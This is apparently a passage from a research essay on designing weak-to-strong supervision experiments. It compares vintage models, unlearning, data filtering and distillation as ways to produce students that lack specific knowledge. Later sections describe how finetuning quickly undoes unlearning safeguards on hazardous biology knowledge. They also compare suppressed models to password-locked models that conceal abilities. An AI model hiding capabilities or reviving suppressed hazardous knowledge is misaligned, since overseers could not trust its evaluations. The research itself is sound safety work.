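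Training a smaller model on the same text is an easy way to build a weaker supervisor with the same cutoff. GPT-1914 cost an estimated $1,440 to train. Liu trained a 294-million-parameter model on the Lüshi-1840 corpus in about four hours on one processor. The supervisor shouldn't be a small modern model, because its training data might include the answers. That would raise its score on the test questions and make the student's gain look too small.

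Some suitable pairs already exist for more recent events. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes the TiMaGPT models, which are the size of the smallest GPT-2 and have yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. ChronoGPT, which Arunkumar and colleagues used as a baseline, has a 1.55-billion-parameter model for each of those years. A TiMaGPT model could label questions for the ChronoGPT model with the same cutoff, although neither is strong by current standards.

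Weak-to-strong training would also avoid one source of contamination. Researchers can train a base model directly on the supervisor's yes-or-no labels, without first using material from modern models to teach it to hold a conversation.

The matched control is harder to build. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on web text, so the two models' training texts differ in style, subject matter and quality as well as in coverage of later events. Liu made a closer comparison by adding court records from after 1820 and some later books to a copy of the Lüshi-1840 corpus. The additions increased the training text by only 2.7%, but a small model trained with them assigned much higher probability to later events than one trained without them. Researchers could train two students, one with the added texts and one without, and give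 both the same weak labels.

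## Can the knowledge be removed from a trained student?

Vintage models lack later knowledge, but they are also too weak to be convincing students. Removing knowledge from a modern model might avoid this problem. A researcher could take a capable student, make it forget one subject and then train it on weak labels. The original model would be the matched control.

Most research on machine unlearning aims to protect privacy, respect copyright or keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's answers. For some of these purposes, it may be enough that the model stops giving the information. A weak-to-strong experiment requires more, because the knowledge has to stay gone while the student is trained further.

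### How unlearning works

Most methods finetune the model on a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which contains examples of abilities to keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested three such methods:

- Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the forget set, which makes the target text less likely, and lowers its loss on the retain set.
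- Maximising entropy retrains the model on a substitute for the right answer. On the forget set, the new target is an equal probability for every possible next token, so the model's output becomes uninformative.
- Representation misdirection changes the model's internal activations. It pushes them in a random direction when the model reads forget text and keeps them close to the original when it reads retain text.

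The substitutes can also be whole documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried training on false documents about a subject, much like the ones that taught a model the wrong oven temperature. They found no convincing benefit over leaving out the true documents.

### Removal and suppression

Unlearning can remove knowledge from a model's weights, or only suppress it, so that it stays in the weights but doesn't appear in the model's answers. Lee and colleagues showed that the answers can look the same in both cases.

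In one experiment, researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean.

When the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned much faster than the English-only one. They also trained a new model, with random starting weights, to copy the English-only model. This new model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the formerly bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

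This method matched the outputs of a model that never learned the knowledge as closely as any unlearning method is likely to, but it only suppressed the knowledge.

### The forget-closure and the re-derivation test

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a stricter procedure, meant to test whether a language model that seems to discover something has worked it out or is repeating its training text. It is a position paper with no experiments, and is about scientific discovery rather than weak supervision.

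The procedure starts with a target result, such as a theorem or an algorithm, and its forget-closure. The closure contains:

- direct statements of the result, including proofs and code;
- paraphrases;
- lemmas, meaning smaller results from which the target follows;
- longer chains of reasoning that lead to the target;
- other formulations that give the same answer.

The researcher removes all of this and then audits the model by asking about paraphrases and indirect routes to the result, probing the model's activations for traces, and checking whether a little further training brings the knowledge back. The researcher also tests unrelated abilities for damage. Finally, the researcher gives the model axioms and tools from outside the closure and requires it to derive the result in a form that a program can verify.

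One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt (KMP) algorithm, which finds a pattern in a text. The obvious method tries every position in turn and starts the comparison again after each mismatch. If the text is a million As and the pattern is 999 As followed by a B, this takes almost a billion comparisons. KMP uses repetition within the pattern to avoid going back over the text, so it needs only about two million.

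Yang would remove the algorithm, its code and the explanations behind it, then ask the model for an efficient method. Test cases would check the running time as well as the output, because the obvious, slower method also finds every match.

As with the damp steel tank, it is hard to decide where to stop deleting. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a complete closure would include the axioms too. For KMP, Yang suggests that the model could reason about prefix functions, which record where a pattern repeats its own beginning. But prefix functions are the algorithm's central idea, so an explanation of them arguably belongs in the closure.

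Yang expects either outcome to be informative, but failure would be hard to interpret because unlearning might have damaged some skill that the derivation needs and the general tests don't measure.

A weak-to-strong version would need a supervisor and many questions. For example, the student could judge whether a program's running time grows in proportion to the length of its input. Suppose the supervisor says no whenever a program has one loop inside another. This is right for the obvious search method but wrong for KMP, which usually has a nested loop and is still fast. A student will correct the supervisor if it works out why the inner loop can't run very often, or if it remembers reading that KMP is fast. The unlearning is supposed to remove that memory.

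### Unlearning scientific claims

Current methods struggle even with paraphrases, the easiest part of the closure to identify. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, August 2026) tested five methods on OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3-8B. All five were versions of gradient difference or of negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the target answers as bad examples and makes them less likely. None directly altered internal representations.

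The researchers took 438 claims from papers in computer science, medicine and a set of retracted articles. The papers came from a text collection used to train OLMo models. GPT-5 wrote up to eight questions about each claim, including multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The researchers divided the questions into two sets, applied unlearning to one, and tested the model on both. If unlearning had removed the claim itself, scores should have fallen on both sets.

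The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning the first set. MMLU is a general knowledge test with four options per question.

| Model, method and subject | Unlearned questions | Paraphrased questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference, computer science | 94 → 58 | 89 → 88 | 59 → 56 |
| OLMo, gradient difference, medicine | 79 → 36 | 66 → 61 | 59 → 57 |
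| Llama, NPO with retain set, medicine | 72 → 27 | 56 → 15 | 65 → 47 |
| Llama, NPO with retain set, retracted papers | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 65 → 51 |

In the OLMo rows, the model could no longer answer the questions it had trained on but could still answer most of the paraphrases. Paul and colleagues conclude from this usual pattern that the methods mostly suppress particular wordings. In the Llama rows, scores fell sharply on both the original questions and the paraphrases, but the model also lost 14 to 18 points on MMLU. A student that damaged would no longer be fair to compare with the original model.

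The damage was easy to miss because, in the same two experiments, Llama still did well on background questions about the same papers. In medicine, its score on them rose from 83% to 94%. This knowledge probably survived because the retain set covered it. Checking for damage therefore requires questions from outside the retain set.

Unlearning without a retain set could do even more harm. One version of NPO reduced OLMo's MMLU score to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the model still correctly answered 54% of the questions it was meant to unlearn.

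The true-or-false results also suggest that the model had learned to avoid certain answers. After gradient difference on computer science, OLMo got 68 of the 101 unlearned true-or-false questions wrong and none of the 101 paraphrased ones. A model that had lost the knowledge and was guessing would miss about half. In the paper's sample questions, a true statement is paired with a false one about the same claim. If most of the true statements ended up in the unlearned set, OLMo may have learned to answer "false", which would also explain its perfect score on the paraphrased set. Both explanations fit these scores better than lost knowledge does.

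When forgetting spread to the paraphrases, the claim tended to come from a paper with fewer citations. Paul and colleagues suggest that widely cited claims are harder to unlearn because the model has learned them from many texts. If so, obscure facts would be better targets for a weak-to-strong experiment than famous ones like KMP.

### How much comes back

Paul and colleagues mostly tested models straight after unlearning, so their results don't show how long the forgetting would last. Other experiments suggest it often wouldn't last long. O'Brien and colleagues report that further finetuning has consistently undone existing safeguards of this kind, usually within a few hundred steps.

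Lee and colleagues found the same with all three unlearning methods they tested. Immediately after unlearning, the models appeared to have lost the ability, but they regained much of it with a moderate amount of further training. Methods designed to resist relearning did somewhat better at first, but they also became less effective as training continued.

Finetuning on unrelated text can also bring back suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suppressed knowledge of certain areas of biology with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on an unwanted topic. They then finetuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, and the suppression quickly wore off. Models that had never learned the material showed no such change.

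### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues made those last models with a more compute-intensive approach, removing the unwanted text before pretraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design but differed in which documents the researchers had left out.

A program searched each document for 6,178 technical terms. The strictest filter dropped every document with at least two of them, which was 8 to 9% of the total. In the last stage of training, a milder version passed these documents to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training a model. The main expense was pretraining, which took about five days on 128 processors for each model. The contract for all the runs came to $476,000.

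On multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34 to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, they did no better than guessing. This suggests that much of their advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice test came from clues in the options. On the full benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%.

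The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted relearning the missing subject through 10,000 steps of finetuning on text about it, which is more than ten times as much finetuning as the best earlier methods could withstand. They could still read and reason about the subject, and could answer questions about it when the prompt included a relevant passage.

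This is close to what a weak-to-strong experiment needs, and a matched control already exists because O'Brien and colleagues released their models. But the models are weak for their size. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the full benchmark, compared with 72% for the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the filtering with a harmless subject and a stronger model would make more sense.

A filter based on technical terms deletes the premises along with the answers. In the programming example, the filter would have to remove texts about KMP but keep those that explain how to count a program's steps, and many textbooks cover both on the same page.

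### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues propose an approach that needs less compute. They first unlearn the knowledge with an ordinary method, then train a new, randomly initialised model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, which is called distillation. The new model learns the unlearned model's behaviour but doesn't copy the weights that still hold the suppressed knowledge.

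In the tests with Korean and arithmetic, the distilled models relearned the missing skill much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This resistance depended on how well the unlearning had worked. Representation misdirection worked badly on arithmetic, leaving the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and the student distilled from it was less resistant to relearning.

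To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

They then repaired the damage by distillation. With α at 0 the weights don't change, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from scratch. Larger values of α made the forgetting more durable but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the forgetting was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. They also needed to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision on every document.

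These savings were measured on very small models. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, forgetting lasted longer than with unlearning alone, but MMLU scores were 4.9% lower on average. They suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as pretraining.

Distillation also poses a risk specific to weak-to-strong experiments. It transfers only the abilities that the teacher shows, and weak labels are often meant to elicit knowledge that a model has but doesn't show. If the teacher understands running times but rarely shows this in ordinary text, the distilled student might not learn about them. The ceiling run should reveal this, as it would for a student that had learned too little from invented documents.

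### Weak labels can revive the answers

None of these researchers trained a student on a weaker model's labels, so their results don't provide a PGR. But the results do suggest that weak-to-strong training could reverse a student's unlearning, because it is itself finetuning, usually on questions about the subject the researcher tried to remove.

Suppose a researcher suppresses all of a student's knowledge of KMP, so that it does no better than chance on questions about the algorithm's running time. The researcher then trains the student on thousands of labels from the supervisor that judges running time by nested loops. Afterwards, the student correctly labels KMP as fast, although the supervisor would have labeled it slow.

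Training on thousands of questions about programs may have undone the suppression. The student would then be remembering what it once read, though it would look as if it had worked out something its supervisor doesn't understand. This could happen even if the weak labels contained no information about KMP, just as the suppressed biology came back after training on the encyclopedia articles, which didn't teach it.

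A vintage model has no old answers to recover, and neither does a student that has never read about an invented alloy. A distilled student may have some, depending on how much of the old model remains in its weights.

### Controls for revival

A simple control is to finetune a copy of the unlearned student on unrelated labels from the same domain. In the programming example, the labels could mark whether each program contains a syntax error. The copy gets the same kind of text, answer format and amount of training, but no labels about running time. If it then identifies KMP as fast, the finetuning has undone the suppression.

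The copy trained on syntax questions may not show all of the revival, because questions about running time are closer to the suppressed knowledge. The researcher could train another copy on the text of the running-time questions, without labels, to test whether reading them is enough to bring the answers back.

A student with filtered data provides a stronger comparison. It should have no old answers to revive, so if it beats the same supervisor, the gain must have another source. The accuracies in this example are invented, with a supervisor that scores 70%:

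| Student | After unrelated labels | After weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge left in | 85% | 86% |
| Knowledge suppressed | 66% | 80% |
| Knowledge filtered out | 53% | 74% |

The suppressed student beats its supervisor by 10 points, but training on unrelated labels alone had raised it to 66%, well above the 50% it would get by guessing. The filtered student beats the supervisor by only 4 points, so the other 6 points of the suppressed student's gain are suspect. Some of those 6 could still come from inference if the filter deleted premises that the suppressed student kept.

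O'Brien and colleagues ran something close to the control with unrelated labels, but their purpose was to test whether their filtered model scored badly only because it had seen too few multiple-choice questions. They finetuned the filtered and unfiltered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained the blocked terms. Both scores rose by about two points, from 33.9% to 35.8% for the filtered model and from 43.6% to 45.6% for the unfiltered one. With 868 test questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.7 points, so practice with the format made little difference. They didn't report the same test for a model whose knowledge they had suppressed, so these results don't show whether such finetuning would revive suppressed knowledge.

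The researcher should also check whether the student has learned a shortcut from the weak labels. If the longest option is usually right, even a poor supervisor's labels may reveal this pattern, and the student could beat the supervisor without recalling or inferring anything. Running the filtered student on the answer options without the questions would expose this.

Learning speed is less helpful here than for telling latent knowledge from absent knowledge. A student may improve after very few labels because it is recovering a suppressed answer, or because it already understands the subject and only needs to learn what the question means.

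Mistakes in the pretraining text could distinguish recall from reasoning. If many texts repeat a false claim, a student that recalls them will repeat it too, while one that reasons from sound premises may not. Retracted papers might contain such claims, although a retraction doesn't always mean the finding was false.

### Does suppressed knowledge resemble superhuman knowledge?

Reviving suppressed knowledge could be the point of the experiment rather than a flaw in it. A suppressed student has latent knowledge, as Burns and colleagues expect a superhuman model to have, so weak labels that bring this knowledge back have elicited it. Unlearning would also let researchers choose which knowledge is latent, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining a new model.

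The comparison with a superhuman model fails because the suppressed student learned the answers from human text. Its weights already connect the question to the answer, and unlearning only interferes with that connection. A superhuman model may never have formed one. For example, it might see that a program is unsafe without having connected this to the word "unsafe". Weak labels would have to create that connection in the superhuman model, but they only have to restore it in the suppressed student.

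The encyclopedia experiment makes the difference clearer. If almost any training brings an answer back, its return shows very little about the labels. If weak supervision works, accurate labels should bring back more answers than shuffled or unrelated ones. A researcher could keep only the facts that stay suppressed after unrelated training, then test whether weak labels bring them back. These facts would be better stand-ins for latent superhuman knowledge, although people would still have written the answers down.

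Suppressed students may be more useful for studying concealed knowledge. Gradient difference trains a model away from the right answer, and OLMo's errors on true-or-false questions suggest that this can produce systematic avoidance. A model with this behavior is more like the password-locked models of Hofstätter and colleagues than like a model whose knowledge has not yet been properly elicited.

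If ordinary weak supervision is tested on a student whose knowledge has been suppressed, a failure would be more informative than a success. Suppressed answers are probably easier to recover than knowledge that no human has written down. If weak labels can't recover those answers, even though the student can still reach a high score with correct labels, there is little reason to expect weak labels to work better for superhuman knowledge.
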